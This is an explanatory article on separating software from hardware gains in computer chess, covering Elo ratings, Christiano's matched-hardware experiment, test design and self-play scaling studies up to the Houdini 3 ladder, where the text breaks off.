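# Old and new chess programs on matched hardware: how much of computer chess progress came from software

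## Chess programs, ratings and the question of what made them stronger

In 1951, Alan Turing published the first program able to play a complete game of chess, and he carried out its instructions himself with pencil and paper, according to *Historic trends in chess AI*, a case study by the research group AI Impacts. The programs of the 1950s played like novices. The best programs of 2026 are far stronger than any human player, and they run on an ordinary laptop.

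Between 1990 and 2026, programmers found better ways for chess programs to choose a move, and engineers built computers that do far more calculation in the same time. A 2026 program on a 2026 laptop beats a 1990 program on a 1990 machine for both reasons, and the result of the game does not show how much each contributed.

The milestones are ambiguous in the same way. Kenneth Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* traces them on the rating scale used for human players, where 2200 marks a master and 2500 a grandmaster. In 1978 David Levy, an International Master rated 2380, could still beat the program Chess 4.7. Cray Blitz and Belle passed 2200 in the early 1980s, Hitech passed 2400 in 1988, and Deep Thought reached 2552 soon afterwards. Its successor, Deep Blue, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The leading machines from Belle to Deep Blue relied on circuits built only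 for chess. Yet by 2009 Pocket Fritz, a program running on a phone, could score 9.5 points out of 10 in a tournament against human opponents. Chip makers and programmers both contributed to that result, but it would take a further test to tell who contributed more.

### How an engine chooses a move

An engine is a program that chooses chess moves, not including the board display or user interface. It has three parts. The first stores the position and lists the legal moves. The second, the evaluation, gives a position a numerical score. The third, the search, examines possible continuations and applies the evaluation at the end of each.

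Evaluation traditionally starts with material. With a pawn worth 1, Regan gives typical values of 3 to 3.5 for a knight or bishop, about 5 for a rook and 8.5 to 10 for a queen. Programmers then add corrections for factors such as king safety, piece mobility and the shape of the pawn chain. (Since 2020 the leading engine, Stockfish, has used a small neural network called NNUE for evaluation.) No such formula is accurate enough on its own for good play, which is why engines search.

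To see how the search works, suppose White has two possible moves and Black has two replies to each. One ply is a move by one side, so this is a search to a depth of two plies. White's first option is a quiet move, after which Black's replies lead to positions that the evaluation scores at +1 and +3 for White. The second is an attack on Black's queen, which leaves White at +9 if Black overlooks it and −2 if Black answers correctly. Black will choose whichever reply is worse for White, so the quiet move is worth +1 and the attack is worth −2. The engine therefore plays the quiet move. Programmers call this procedure minimax because it takes the minimum at Black's turns and the maximum at White's.

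Alpha-beta pruning lets the engine choose the same move at the same depth while examining fewer positions. Once the engine has scored the quiet move at +1 and found a reply that makes the attack worth −2, it can skip Black's remaining reply, because the attack is already worse than the quiet move. Here it skips one position out of four, but in a real search it skips whole branches.

Savings of this kind matter because the number of positions multiplies with every ply. A typical chess position has 30 to 40 legal moves. At 35 moves per position, a full search has to score 1,225 positions after two plies, about 1.5 million after four and more than 1.8 billion after six. Regan puts the growth at about sixfold per ply for alpha-beta pruning that tries the best moves first, which reduces the total at six plies to around 47,000. Later methods, which search unpromising moves less deeply, bring the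 factor below two. The table shows how much deeper a machine a thousand times faster could search at each of those factors. If work grows by a factor *b* with each ply, the extra depth in plies is log(1,000)/log(*b*).

| Method of search | Growth in work per extra ply | Extra plies from a machine 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Every legal move | 35 times | 1.9 |
| Alpha-beta pruning, good move order | 6 times | 3.9 |
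| Later selective methods | 2 times | 10 |

The last row makes the selective methods look somewhat better than they are, because they examine fewer positions per ply. Regan points out that an engine which searches some moves to only half the stated depth may miss a forced checkmate until the stated depth is twice as great. Even allowing for this, how much strength a faster machine adds depends on the program running on it, so the rating points gained from hardware and software cannot simply be added together.

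To compare engines fairly, testers need to measure how much calculation each one had available. This amount, called compute, is machine speed multiplied by thinking time per move. Testers state speed in nodes per second, where a node is one position that the engine examines during its search. On the laptop that the German tester Stefan Pohl (2026) uses for his rating list, Stockfish 19 examines about 500,000 nodes per second on a single processor thread, or about five million in ten seconds. A machine half as fast would need twenty seconds. Node counts are useful for comparing one engine at different speeds but less so for comparing different engines, since a program with an elaborate evaluation spends longer on each node and may get more out of it. Memory also complicates comparisons, because engines store positions they have already scored to avoid searching them again.

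### What an Elo rating measures

Chess players measure strength on the Elo scale, which the World Chess Federation adopted around 1970. The scale rests on one assumption, that the difference between two ratings predicts the average score between the players. A win counts as 1 point, a draw as half a point and a loss as 0. If one player stands *d* points above another, the stronger player's expected score per game is

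expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

For a gap of 100 points, the exponent is −0.25, 10^(−0.25) is 0.562, and 1/1.562 is 0.64, so the stronger player should score 64 points from 100 games. A gap of 280 points gives 0.83. A gap of 1,000 points gives 0.997, so the weaker player should score one point, from a win or two draws, in about 317 games. Among human players, the formula slightly overestimates the favourite's score. It predicts just under 76% for a 200-point gap, but Regan notes that real scores are below 75%.

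Engine testers mostly use the formula in reverse. They play a match and calculate the rating gap from the score. In Pohl's tests, Stockfish 16, released in 2023, scored 36.9% against Stockfish 19. The formula gives a gap of 93 points for that score, and his list shows 94. The method becomes unreliable when scores are extreme, because a score of 100–0 shows that the gap is large but very little about how large.

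Draws also compress the top of the rating scale. Regan describes an argument that chess has a rating ceiling. If an engine can draw a fixed share of its games against any opponent, even a perfect player can be rated only a limited amount above it. Suppose today's best engine drew one game in ten against perfect play and lost the rest. It would score 5%, which the Elo formula converts to a gap of about 510 points. A perfect player could not extend its lead beyond that by playing this engine. So a slowdown in Elo gains near the top doesn't necessarily mean that programmers have run out of ideas.

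### Ratings from different pools

The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every player's rating in a group changes none of the formula's predictions. A player's absolute rating therefore depends on who is in the pool and where the list keeper sets the zero. Lists that draw on different pools do not share a zero.

As of 11 November 2026, the top entry on Pohl's list of Stockfish tests, on his site *Stefan Pohl Computer Chess*, is a development version of Stockfish dated 25 October 2026, with a rating of 3914. Pohl fixes the rating of the latest official release, Stockfish 19, at 3905 and rates every other entry on 3,000 games against it. The pool is therefore very narrow, and the development version's lead of 9 points is barely larger than the margin of error of 8.

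Other testers give different ratings for the same program. The previous release, Stockfish 18, appears on all the lists below. CCRL and CEGT are volunteer groups that run many engine games. The CCRL figures come from Banks (2026), *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, and the CEGT figure comes from Schüle (2026), *CEGT – rating lists February 15th 2026*.

| List | Rating of Stockfish 18 |
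|---|---|
| CEGT, standard chess, one processor | 3612 |
| CCRL, Chess324 (a variant with partly shuffled starting positions) | 3829 |
| Pohl, standard chess, one processor thread | 3875 |
| CCRL, Chess960 (a variant with a shuffled back rank) | 4093 |

The highest figure exceeds the lowest by 481 points. Some of the spread may come from differences between the chess variants, but Pohl and CEGT both test standard chess and their figures still differ by 263 points. The order at the top can also change between lists. The engine Reckless 0.9.0 is 8 points ahead of Stockfish 18 on the CCRL Chess960 list and 7 points behind it on the Chess324 list. These lists predate any CCRL result for Stockfish 19.

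Rating differences within one pool are safer to use than absolute ratings, but they also depend on the test conditions. The Stockfish developers' release note for version 19 reports a gain of up to 44 points over version 18, while Pohl measures 30. He selected his openings to reduce draws, and they favour White so heavily that Black won only 40 of 27,000 games. An Elo gain from a new version is therefore specific to the time limit, openings and opponents used in the test.

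Comparisons with people need the same caution, because engines now play almost entirely against other engines. Pohl writes that "realistic" Elo numbers for them no longer exist, and he labels his own figures Celo, for computer Elo. It is therefore not valid to take Magnus Carlsen's 2882 of May 2014, the highest human rating that Regan records, subtract it from an engine's 3914, and conclude from the formula that Carlsen would score one point in some 380 games. A time handicap gives a better indication of the gap. In 2020 the Stockfish developers estimated that version 11, on a four-core processor, could play level with the human champion while using a thousandth of the champion's time. That estimate did not come from a match, and it is now six years and eight major versions old.

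### Better software, bigger computers, and the fit between them

The obvious way to divide the credit is into hardware and software. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (July 2021), argued for three factors:

- better software;
- bigger computers;
- software that is better adapted to bigger computers.

Christiano measures progress by how much compute an engine needs to reach a fixed level of play, rather than by how many Elo points it has gained. If a new engine needs a tenth of the compute that an old one needed, the software has improved tenfold. The result depends on the level chosen. Programmers write each engine for the machines of their day, so a new engine may be only somewhat more efficient than an old one at reaching the standard of 1995 but far more efficient at reaching today's. Part of the advantage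 at today's standard comes from adaptation, meaning software improvements that help only on machines more powerful than those the old engine's programmers had in mind.

A new evaluation might judge positions more accurately but take four times as long per node. The lost search depth may make the engine play worse than before on a slow machine, but it matters less on a fast one, where the better judgement wins games. Whether the change counts as progress therefore depends on the computer. Real engines may differ in the same way. In the discussion under Christiano's post, a commenter called hippke, who had already run tests at different speeds, compared Leela Chess Zero, which relies on a large neural network, with traditional engines. He or she reported that Leela gains slightly more from extra compute and does worse when compute is scarce.

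AI forecasters want to separate the three factors so they can tell what more research effort would achieve by itself. Christiano is particularly concerned with a future in which developers use AI to develop AI, enormously increasing the effort that goes into software. A forecaster who counts adaptation as pure software progress will expect too much from that effort, since adaptation helps only when computers also become more powerful.

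Chess has an unusually long record and an unusually clear measure of success, though Christiano concedes that it is not the most relevant domain for such a forecast. He thought public information was enough to separate the gains due to better software from those due to bigger computers, but not to measure how far engines were adapted to the hardware of their time. So he offered a prize of up to $10,000 for an experiment that would run old and new engines on each other's hardware.

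## How a comparison on matched hardware is designed and scored

The experiment Christiano wanted needs at least four ratings, one for each pairing of an old or new engine with an old or new machine. In the discussion under *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, hippke proposed this design with a PC and an engine from each of 1997 and 2021. Testers often measure only two or three of the four pairings, and some of their disagreements come from the pairings they leave out.

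### Four ratings and two orders of counting

The ratings in this table are invented.

| | Old machine | New machine |
|---|---|---|
| Old engine | 2400 | 2800 |
| New engine | 3000 | 3500 |

Suppose an old engine on an old machine is rated 2400, and a new engine on a new machine is rated 3500, a gain of 1,100 points. If a tester changes the engine first, the rating rises to 3000, so the tester credits software with 600 points and hardware with 500. If the tester changes the machine first, the rating rises to 2800, so hardware is credited with 400 points and software with 700. Software's share is 55% in the first case and 64% in the second, although both calculations use the same four ratings and the ratings contain no error.

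The discrepancy is the interaction between the two changes: 3500 − 3000 − 2800 + 2400 = 100. The new machine adds 400 points to the old engine and 500 to the new one, so the extra 100 appear only when both changes are in place. Neither order of making the changes is a better basis for assigning those points. A common compromise is to average the two orders, which gives software 650 points (59%) and hardware 450. This average is the Shapley value from game theory, and it extends to three or more causes by averaging over every possible order. Adaptation should produce a positive interaction, but the average hides it by splitting it equally between software and hardware, so it is better to publish all four ratings. Even then, draws near the top of the scale can reduce the new engine's measured gain from the new machine and make adaptation look smaller than it is.

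The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) has published real ratings of this kind, keeping older engines on its list as it moved to faster machines. Dann Corbit posted the SSDF list of 11 December 2014 in Constance's forum thread *Strength improvements due to software rather than hardware*. In that list, three families of engines have an older and a newer version rated on both a 1.2 GHz Athlon with 256 MB of memory and a four-core 2.4 GHz Q6600 with 2 GB.

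| Versions | Old engine, Athlon | Old engine, Q6600 | New engine, Athlon | New engine, Q6600 | Software gain, Athlon / Q6600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fritz 8 and 11 | 2780 | 2896 | 2911 | 3060 | 131 / 164 |
| Junior 8 and 10.1 | 2754 | 2860 | 2862 | 2966 | 108 / 106 |
| Shredder 8 and 11 | 2800 | 2884 | 2895 | 3012 | 95 / 128 |

For Fritz, the software share is 47% or 59%, depending on whether the software or the hardware is upgraded first. The interaction is 33 points for both Fritz and Shredder and −2 for Junior. Each rating has a margin of error of roughly 17 to 29 points. Each interaction is calculated from four ratings, whose errors combine to between 40 and 50 points, so all three interactions could be zero. A few years of progress is probably too short a span for this test.

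Testers who lack results for some of the cells tend to estimate them with a rule of thumb. *Are improvements in computer chess due mostly to hardware or software?* (VandeWettering, 2014) summarises a calculation by Robert Hyatt, who wrote the engine Crafty. Hyatt measured a gain of 360 points between the 1995 and 2010 versions of Crafty on the same hardware. He estimated the gain from hardware at 800 points, based on a thousandfold increase in speed, or ten doublings, at about 80 points each. That would put software at about a third of the total. But the 800 points are an extrapolation, and Hyatt himself doubted that the old Crafty on its old machine was 1,100 points weaker. He trusted only the ratio between the two gains.

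### Why the new engine must also run on the old machine

Testing programs only on modern hardware can hide how the new program performs on old hardware. In 2008, krazyken argued in *Hardware vs Software* that software had improved greatly, citing a match in which Deep Fritz 11 beat Deep Fritz 8 by 31½ to 8½ on equal hardware. Don Dailey, a chess programmer, objected that a match on a modern machine tests only how well a modern program runs on the hardware it was written for. He compared it to a race between someone driving a car and someone who cannot drive and has to go on foot. He wanted to see Deep Fritz 11 tested on the old hardware.

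Hyatt, in the same thread, proposed a separate category for software features that only fast hardware makes possible. His example was the null move, in which the engine skips its turn and lets the opponent move twice in a row. If the engine's position still looks good after a shortened search, it stops searching that line. Hyatt argued that shortening the search by three plies would fail badly on a 60 MHz Pentium because the search was already shallow. Uri Blass replied that the same reduction had worked in blitz games on fast machines, so it should also work in slow tournament games on a Pentium. A slow machine with a long thinking time can examine as many positions as a fast machine with a short one.

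Blass's point has become stronger since developers began testing engines in extremely fast games. In *Computer chess progress over say the last 20 years?*, a poster called syzygy told Hyatt that such testing had left engines perfectly tuned for normal games on 20-year-old hardware. The arithmetic is at least plausible. Stockfish's short tests give each side 10 seconds plus 0.1 seconds per move, or 16 seconds for a 60-move game. A machine 500 times slower would take a little over two hours to do the same calculation, about what a player gets in a serious tournament game. If syzygy is right, engines may have adapted to faster processors less than Hyatt supposed, but only games at the old speed can settle the question.

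Memory needs to be tested separately from processor speed. In the thread *The future of computer chess* (2025), Christopher Whittington preferred to separate better algorithms, faster processors, and algorithms that became possible only with more memory. The four-cell table combines speed and memory into one "machine". Separating them would take eight cells, with each engine tested at both speeds and both memory sizes. Christiano asked for something close to this, a plot of each engine's Elo against nodes per move with old and new amounts of memory.

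### Elo gap and compute ratio

A tester can report the result of a match between two engines as the Elo gap at equal compute, or as a compute ratio, which is how many times more compute the weaker engine needs to play as well as the stronger one. The ratio is easier to compare with the growth in machine speed, since both are multiples.

The two measures do not always change together. *Useful data*, a page on the Stockfish project's wiki, gives results for Stockfish 17 against Stockfish 14 at equal and unequal times. The developers used two sets of openings, one that favours White and one of ordinary three-move openings. The ratios for the shorter games below are interpolated between the nearest time settings.

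| Time per side | Openings | Elo gap at equal time | Extra time Stockfish 14 needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s + 0.1 s per move | Favouring White | 165 | about 6.5 times |
| 10 s + 0.1 s per move | Ordinary | 108 | about 5 times |
| 60 s + 0.6 s per move | Favouring White | 164 | more than 8 times |
| 60 s + 0.6 s per move | Ordinary | 72 | more than 8 times |

With the openings that favour White, the Elo gap is almost the same in short and long games. The compute ratio is much larger in long games, because extra time adds fewer points there and the older version needs more of it to catch up. The developers put the ratio at 6 for short games and 16 for long ones. Their published results don't reach 16. They stop at eight times as much time for the older version, with Stockfish 17 still 46 points ahead. The developers use the lower figure in the Stockfish 17 release note, where they promise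 users of version 14 the same quality of analysis "at least 6 times faster".

The choice of openings affects the Elo gap more than the ratio. Ordinary openings produce more draws, which pull the score towards 50% and cut the gap in long games from 164 to 72 points. To correct for this, the developers count pairs of games, in which the engines play the same opening once with each colour. They compare how many pairs each engine won, counting a 2–0 result double, and ignore pairs that finished 1–1. On this measure, the gap in long games is 221 points with one set of openings and 205 with the other.

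Some researchers convert Elo into compute with a formula instead of playing games at unequal times. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a methodological survey, takes a gap of *g* points to mean that the newer engine is more efficient by a factor of

efficiency factor = e^(*g*/142.987)

At that rate, a doubling is worth 99 points. The constant matches the Stockfish wiki's figure of 1.43 points for each 1% of extra speed in 60-second games. The developers measured that figure on speed-ups of no more than 16%, so applying it to gaps of hundreds of points is risky. For the 165-point gap between Stockfish 14 and 17, the formula gives a factor of 3.2, which is about half the ratio found in short games and far below the ratio found in long games.

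Rating gaps also gave misleading estimates of the compute factor for an older pair of versions. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), hippke found by direct play that Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times the compute to match Stockfish 13. The two versions were 379 points apart on the CCRL list but 631 points apart in the developers' own tests, where versions of Stockfish play only each other, which tends to produce larger gaps. The formula converts 379 points into a factor of 14 and 631 into a factor of 83.

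### Christiano's two matches

Christiano's design asks for compute ratios directly, at two different levels of play.

In the old-hardware match, the old engine plays on the kind of machine it was written for, and the tester reduces the new engine's compute until it can only just win. In the invented table above, the tester would start with the new engine at 3000 on the old machine and slow it down until it plays at 2400. The result measures improvement at the old programmers' task. Christiano notes that it may understate what programmers could have achieved, because they stopped trying to write the best engine for slow machines.

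In the new-hardware match, the new engine plays on its own modern machine, and the tester increases the old engine's compute until it can compete. In the table, extra compute alone has to raise the old engine's rating from 2800 to 3500. The resulting compute ratio includes both the general improvement and the new engine's adaptation to large machines.

Christiano supposed, for example, that the new engine might win the old-hardware match with 1% of the old machine's compute, while the old engine might need 10,000 times the new machine's compute to compete in the new-hardware match. The software improvement would then be a factor of 100 at the old standard of play and 10,000 at the new one, and the factor of 100 between them would be due to adaptation. He expected most published estimates of software progress to fall between these two kinds of figure, depending on the hardware the tester used.

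He suggested the version of Fritz that won the 1995 world computer championship as the old engine and the Stockfish that won season 20 of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) as the new one. For the old-hardware match, though, he wanted whichever modern engine worked best on tiny computers. He also wanted to exclude opening books, endgame tables and learned heuristics if producing them had taken more compute than the old programmers had available, because measuring compute only during games would leave out that earlier work. He thought the new-hardware match might take too much compute to finish, and would then accept rough bounds from a handful of games. This worry was reasonable, since according to syzygy, Fruit 2.1, a strong engine of 2005, lost heavily to a 2020 Stockfish even with a thousand times as much time.

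Christiano offered at least $1,000 for any plausible version of the experiment within about three months, or for public data that would let him work out a similar number. The full $10,000 prize required a clean, convincing experiment with transparent methods, and he planned a waiting period during which others could earn smaller prizes for replications or objections. Desk research, such as an estimate of all the money spent on developing chess engines, could earn $100 to $1,000. He warned entrants that his decisions would be "completely unaccountable".

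The writer Gwern soon pointed out that hippke had already done part of the work, and Christiano said he would probably pay hippke $1,000 and Gwern $100. The rest of the prize depended on running old engines on new hardware, publishing the raw data, controlling more carefully for memory and endgame tables, and inviting criticism of the numbers.

### Setting the speeds and running the games

The tester starts by measuring nodes per second. Recent versions of Stockfish have a "speedtest" command for this. For old machines, hippke thought published benchmarks were good enough. Christiano asked for four speeds, one for each engine on each machine. A single speed-up figure for the hardware is not enough, because one program may gain more than another from the same new processor.

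Next, the tester converts speed into thinking time. hippke estimated that Stockfish examined 9.2 million nodes per second on the machine behind CCRL's blitz list and had about 4 seconds per move, or 36.8 million nodes. To imitate a machine 100 times slower, the tester gives Stockfish 0.04 seconds per move. At 1,000 times slower, it would get 4 milliseconds, and small delays in passing moves between programs begin to matter. Stockfish avoids this problem with a setting that measures its time budget in nodes instead of seconds.

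Testers usually run the games with cutechess-cli, which plays two engines against each other without a graphical board. The user gives it the location of each engine, the time limits and the number of rounds. In hippke's example, one engine had 10 seconds for 40 moves, the other had 20 seconds, and they changed colours over 100 rounds. To find a compute ratio, the tester repeats the match at different time odds until the score is even.

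Old engines can be awkward to connect. Fritz didn't support UCI, the standard protocol engines use to communicate with other programs, until version 7 in 2001. On Stefan Pohl's advice, hippke switched to Rebel 6.0, which its author, Ed Schröder, had adapted to UCI. The slow adapter would have made Rebel lose on time, so hippke allowed the engine to overrun by up to a second.

Christiano also wanted at least a check against a third engine. A direct match may give too much weight to one engine's particular advantage against the other. If both engines play the same set of outside opponents, their ratings depend less on how their two styles match up.

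Engines that search the same number of nodes can use different amounts of compute, and an experiment in *Useful data* suggests how large the resulting error can be. Stockfish normally updates part of its network's calculation after each move instead of redoing all of it. When the developers switched this shortcut off, speed on one machine fell from 1.29 million nodes per second to 0.70 million, and the engine lost 68 points in timed games. Both versions evaluate positions identically, so they should play equally well at equal node counts, and a tester who compared them that way would miss the improvement entirely.

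Search depth is an even worse unit of comparison. From the starting position, Stockfish 10 needs about 338 times as many nodes as Stockfish 17 to reach depth 49, largely because the newer version skips far more moves.

### What else changes besides the engine and the processor

The effect of memory on playing strength depends on how much a program has relative to the number of nodes it searches. In 60-second games, Stockfish 15.1 showed no measurable loss when its developers cut its table of stored positions from 64 MB to 16 MB, but it lost 48 points when they cut it to 1 MB. In games four times as long, it was 95 points weaker with 1 MB than with 256 MB. The developers advise keeping the table less than 30% full on average, and the Stockfish FAQ recommends 16 MB for 10-second games and 192 MB for three-minute games on one thread. For ordinary settings, hippke's estimate of only a few points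 is therefore sound. It is less reliable for the new-hardware match, because Rebel 6.0 accepts at most 512 MB. If it gets thousands of times its usual thinking time, the table may fill up and make its software look worse than it is.

**Openings.** An engine's own opening book has only a small effect, according to hippke, who gives no figure. The positions from which testers start the games can matter much more. In one Stockfish tournament with the same engines and time limits throughout, the gap between versions 7 and 15 was 555, 628 or 661 points, depending on which of three sets of openings was used.

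Endgame tables are databases of perfect play for positions with few pieces. hippke estimates that the largest ones, which cover seven pieces and take up 140 TB, add about 50 points. In direct tests, the six-piece tables added about 15 points to Stockfish versions 6 to 11 and 3 points to version 15. For version 17.1, Uski's *Brand-new Stockfish tablebase test* quotes a gain of 1.3 points over 50,000 games, with a margin of error of 1.5. It therefore hardly matters whether the tester allows a modern engine to use the tables.

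An engine ponders when it thinks during the opponent's turn. Christiano thought this might change the compute by up to a factor of two, while hippke estimated a benefit of roughly 30% more thinking time, with the engine guessing the opponent's move correctly about 60% of the time. Testers can turn off pondering for both sides.

Eight cores are worth less than one core running eight times as fast, because the cores duplicate some of each other's work. In 60-second games, Stockfish gained 179 rating points from using eight threads instead of one, and 218 from having eight times as long to think. If each doubling of thinking time in that range adds the same number of points, eight threads are equivalent to a speed-up of about 5.5. Most engines from before 1996 used multiple cores poorly or not at all. Giving each side one core makes the cleanest comparison, but it leaves out whatever later programmers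 learned about dividing work between cores.

**32-bit and 64-bit code.** A chessboard has 64 squares, so many engines record the position of all the white pawns, for example, in a single 64-bit number. A 32-bit processor must handle that number in two halves. An old 32-bit program run unchanged on a modern machine cannot use the processor's full 64-bit width, so its speed understates the progress in hardware. Recompiling the program for 64 bits fixes this but also gives it the benefit of a modern compiler, which is arguably progress in software.

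Slowing a current version of Stockfish down on a modern processor overstates how well it would play on an old machine, because its neural network relies on instructions that process many numbers at once, which older chips lack. In the discussion under Christiano's post, one commenter recommended Stockfish 11, the last release without the network, as the best choice for poor hardware.

The effect of 64-bit code or a better compiler varies by engine, but a tester who has measured the change in speed can estimate the effect on playing strength. A 16% speed-up gained Stockfish 32 points in 10-second games and 21 points in 60-second games.

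The time limit also affects the result. In the thread *harware vs software advances*, Blass expected new engines to do relatively better with 120 minutes for 40 moves than at blitz. The results for Stockfish 14 and 17 match his expectation when measured by compute ratio. Since hippke's match between Stockfish 3 and 13 used games of 30 seconds or less, its ratio of 32 may be too low for tournament play.

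### How many games a match needs

Suppose an engine's average score is *s* per game and a share *r* of the games are draws. Wins then make up *s* − *r*/2 of the games. To find the variance, square each result (1 for a win, ¼ for a draw), take the average and subtract *s*²:

variance per game = *s*(1 − *s*) − *r*/4

For evenly matched engines, *s* is ½ and the variance is (1 − *r*)/4. Over *n* games, the standard error of the average score is the square root of (1 − *r*)/4*n*, and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side. Near an even score, one percentage point is worth about 6.95 Elo points. Putting these together gives

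95% margin in Elo ≈ 681 × √((1 − *r*)/*n*)

| Share of draws | 100 games | 1,000 games |
|---|---|---|
| None | ±68 | ±22 |
| 30% | ±57 | ±18 |
| 50% | ±48 | ±15 |
| 80% | ±30 | ±10 |

Playing ten times as many games makes the margin only about three times smaller. Draws also reduce the margin, because a draw scores exactly the average of an even match, but they shrink the Elo gap the tester is trying to detect, which offsets some of the gain in precision. Uneven matches require the full variance formula. For the eight-thread Stockfish, which won 476 games, drew 521 and lost 3, the formula gives a margin of 14 points, the same as on the developers' page. When engines play each opening with both colours, the two results are linked, so the margin has to be calculated from pairs of games.

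The 40 games between Deep Fritz 11 and Deep Fritz 8 clearly show which engine was stronger, but they give only a rough estimate of the gap. The score converts to a gap of 228 rating points. With 30% draws, the interval runs from about 140 to 350, so the match is compatible with the 164-point gap on the SSDF list.

In hippke's experience, a useful result takes at least 100 games. That is enough to measure a gap of several hundred Elo points, but not a precise compute ratio. The post gives a compute ratio of 30 to 35 for Stockfish 3 against Stockfish 13. At the 63 Elo points per doubling that hippke measured for Stockfish 3, that range is a margin of only about 7 points either way, which would take some 4,700 games to establish if half were draws. The post does not give the number of games, so the true uncertainty may well be wider.

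Very lopsided matches don't measure a rating gap precisely. When hippke ran Stockfish against Rebel 6.0 overnight, Stockfish won all 1,000 games. The published ratings, with Rebel on a 90 MHz Pentium, were 1,129 points apart. At that gap, the Elo formula implies that the weaker engine draws about one game in 333 (hippke estimated one in 2,199) and has about a 5% chance of drawing none in 1,000. The result therefore makes a gap below about 1,130 points unlikely, but it is consistent with 1,500 or 3,000. A single draw would have put the estimate at 1,320 points, and a second would have lowered it to 1,200.

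Playing more games helps only slowly when the match is this lopsided. A tester can instead build a ladder of intermediate engines, each close enough to the next for both to score regularly. The errors accumulate, so five steps with a margin of 20 points each give a total margin of about 45. The other option is to slow Stockfish down until the score against Rebel is nearly even, where each game gives far more information. As hippke pointed out, that is a different experiment. It measures a compute ratio instead of the Elo gap on a modern machine.

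## What faster hardware does for an unchanged program

Testers can measure the effect of faster hardware by changing only a program's compute. The engine plays a match against a copy of itself that has twice as much time or searches one ply deeper, and the testers convert the score to an Elo difference. The stronger copy then plays one with twice its time or one more ply of depth, and so on. In these tests, doubling the compute has added between 14 and 335 Elo points. Much of that variation comes from differences in how fast the engine was already running.

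### Belle and the early matches

According to *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013), Ken Thompson ran the first well-known tests in the 1970s. He played versions of his program Belle against each other that differed only in search depth. Each extra ply added about 200 points between ratings of 1400 and 2000, but less above 2000, at depths of more than seven plies.

In 1991 David Levy and the computer scientist Monty Newborn estimated that a program must run about six times as fast to search one ply deeper. A factor of six is 2.58 doublings, so a gain of 200 points per ply works out to 77 points per doubling of speed, or 257 points for a machine ten times as fast.

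Newborn followed up Thompson's work with deeper searches and, by Grace's account, found a similar slowdown. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) describes a 1985 follow-up in which Newborn played no games. Belle searched 447 positions to a depth of 11 plies, and Newborn recorded how often a deeper search changed its choice of move. He assumed the new move was usually better. His counts closely matched Thompson's results.

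Levy and Newborn also found that between 1978 and 1989, the best programs gained about 200 points for every extra ply that faster hardware allowed. Grace objects that this would mean better software contributed almost nothing in those eleven years. Most of those programs were also already rated above 2000, where Thompson's tests would predict a gain of less than 200 points per ply.

Other programmers repeated the experiment with their own engines. The table uses the figures Heinz collected and converts plies to doublings with Levy and Newborn's factor of six. TechMate and Zugzwang played with handicaps in time or speed, so their figures need no conversion.

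| Program | Published | Elo per ply | Elo per doubling | Games per match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belle, first series | 1982 | 246 | 95 | 20 |
| Belle, second series | 1983 | 217 | 84 | 20 |
| TechMate | 1988 | – | 156 | 32 to 1,367 |
| Hitech | 1990 | 195 | 75 | 16 |
| Lotech (Hitech with less chess knowledge) | 1990 | 232 | 90 | 16 |
| Zugzwang | 1994 | – | 109 | 50 |
| Phoenix | 1996 | 228 | 88 | 20 |
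| The Turk | 1997 | 200 | 77 | 80 |

The average gains are fairly consistent, but most of the matches were too short to show whether the gain shrinks with depth. In Thompson's first series, the three-ply Belle scored 4 points in 20 games against the four-ply version, which is consistent with a rating gap of anywhere from about 90 to 640 points. Heinz saw no decline in the gain in that series and only a slight hint of one in the second. Thompson's games could not establish that the gain shrinks, though he may have been right that it does.

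In *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess*, Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues (1997) tried to explain why extra plies brought smaller and smaller benefits in Othello and checkers, while in chess the program that searched deeper kept scoring roughly 80%. They argued that chess has diminishing returns too, but that they are hidden because programs still make many mistakes and because games between copies of one program last abnormally long. Heinz doubted that their statistics supported this.

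### Fritz 6 and 14,650 games

Heinz calculated that a convincing test would need at least 1,000 games per match. He ran such a test with Fritz 6, a leading commercial program released in 1999. In each of seven matches, one copy searched a ply deeper than the other. Both copies had 32 MB for stored positions, the same opening book and no endgame tables. In a 2,500-game calibration match between equal copies, White scored 51.4%, so the opening book was fair.

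| Depths in plies | Deeper copy won | Drawn | Deeper copy lost | Elo gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 v 5 | 56.2% | 30.5% | 13.3% | 159 |
| 7 v 6 | 54.8% | 35.5% | 9.7% | 169 |
| 8 v 7 | 48.6% | 40.4% | 11.0% | 137 |
| 9 v 8 | 43.7% | 45.3% | 11.0% | 118 |
| 10 v 9 | 41.3% | 48.5% | 10.2% | 112 |
| 11 v 10 | 38.5% | 51.3% | 10.2% | 101 |
| 12 v 11 | 35.7% | 52.4% | 11.9% | 84 |

The gain from an extra ply of search fell by half, from 169 points to 84. Heinz found with 95% confidence that the gain was smaller at high depths than at low ones, but he had too few games to determine the exact shape of the decline.

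Fritz's returns diminished when measured over equal multiples of speed, which is the fair comparison for a question about hardware because each extra ply multiplies the work. The Chess Programming Wiki's *Depth* page objects to this kind of test and compares equal proportional increases in depth instead. It holds that returns diminish only if a six-ply search beats a five-ply search by more than a twelve-ply search beats a ten-ply one. By that standard Fritz's returns did not diminish, since its two steps from 10 to 12 plies add up to 185 points, compared with 159 for the step from 5 to 6.

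### The Stockfish 8 and Houdini 3 ladders

Later testers covered a much wider range of speeds. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, published by hippke in 2021, reports matches between copies of Stockfish 8, a 2016 engine, given different amounts of time. hippke started from the engine's CCRL rating of 3302, at 40 moves in 15 minutes on a 2.4 GHz Athlon. At about 777,000 nodes per second, the engine would search 17.5 million nodes in the 22.5 seconds available per move. A modern machine ten times as fast could do the same work in 90 seconds for 40 moves. hippke played that version against one with 45 seconds and kept halving the time, for twelve halvings in all.

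By then, Laskos had tested Houdini 3, a leading commercial engine of about 2013, in a series of matches at doubling node counts, reported in *Scaling at 2x nodes (or doubling time control)*. He fixed the number of nodes per move instead of the time. He played 5,000 games at each of the six lowest steps, about 2,000 at each of the next three and 1,000 at each of the last four. The final match took three days.

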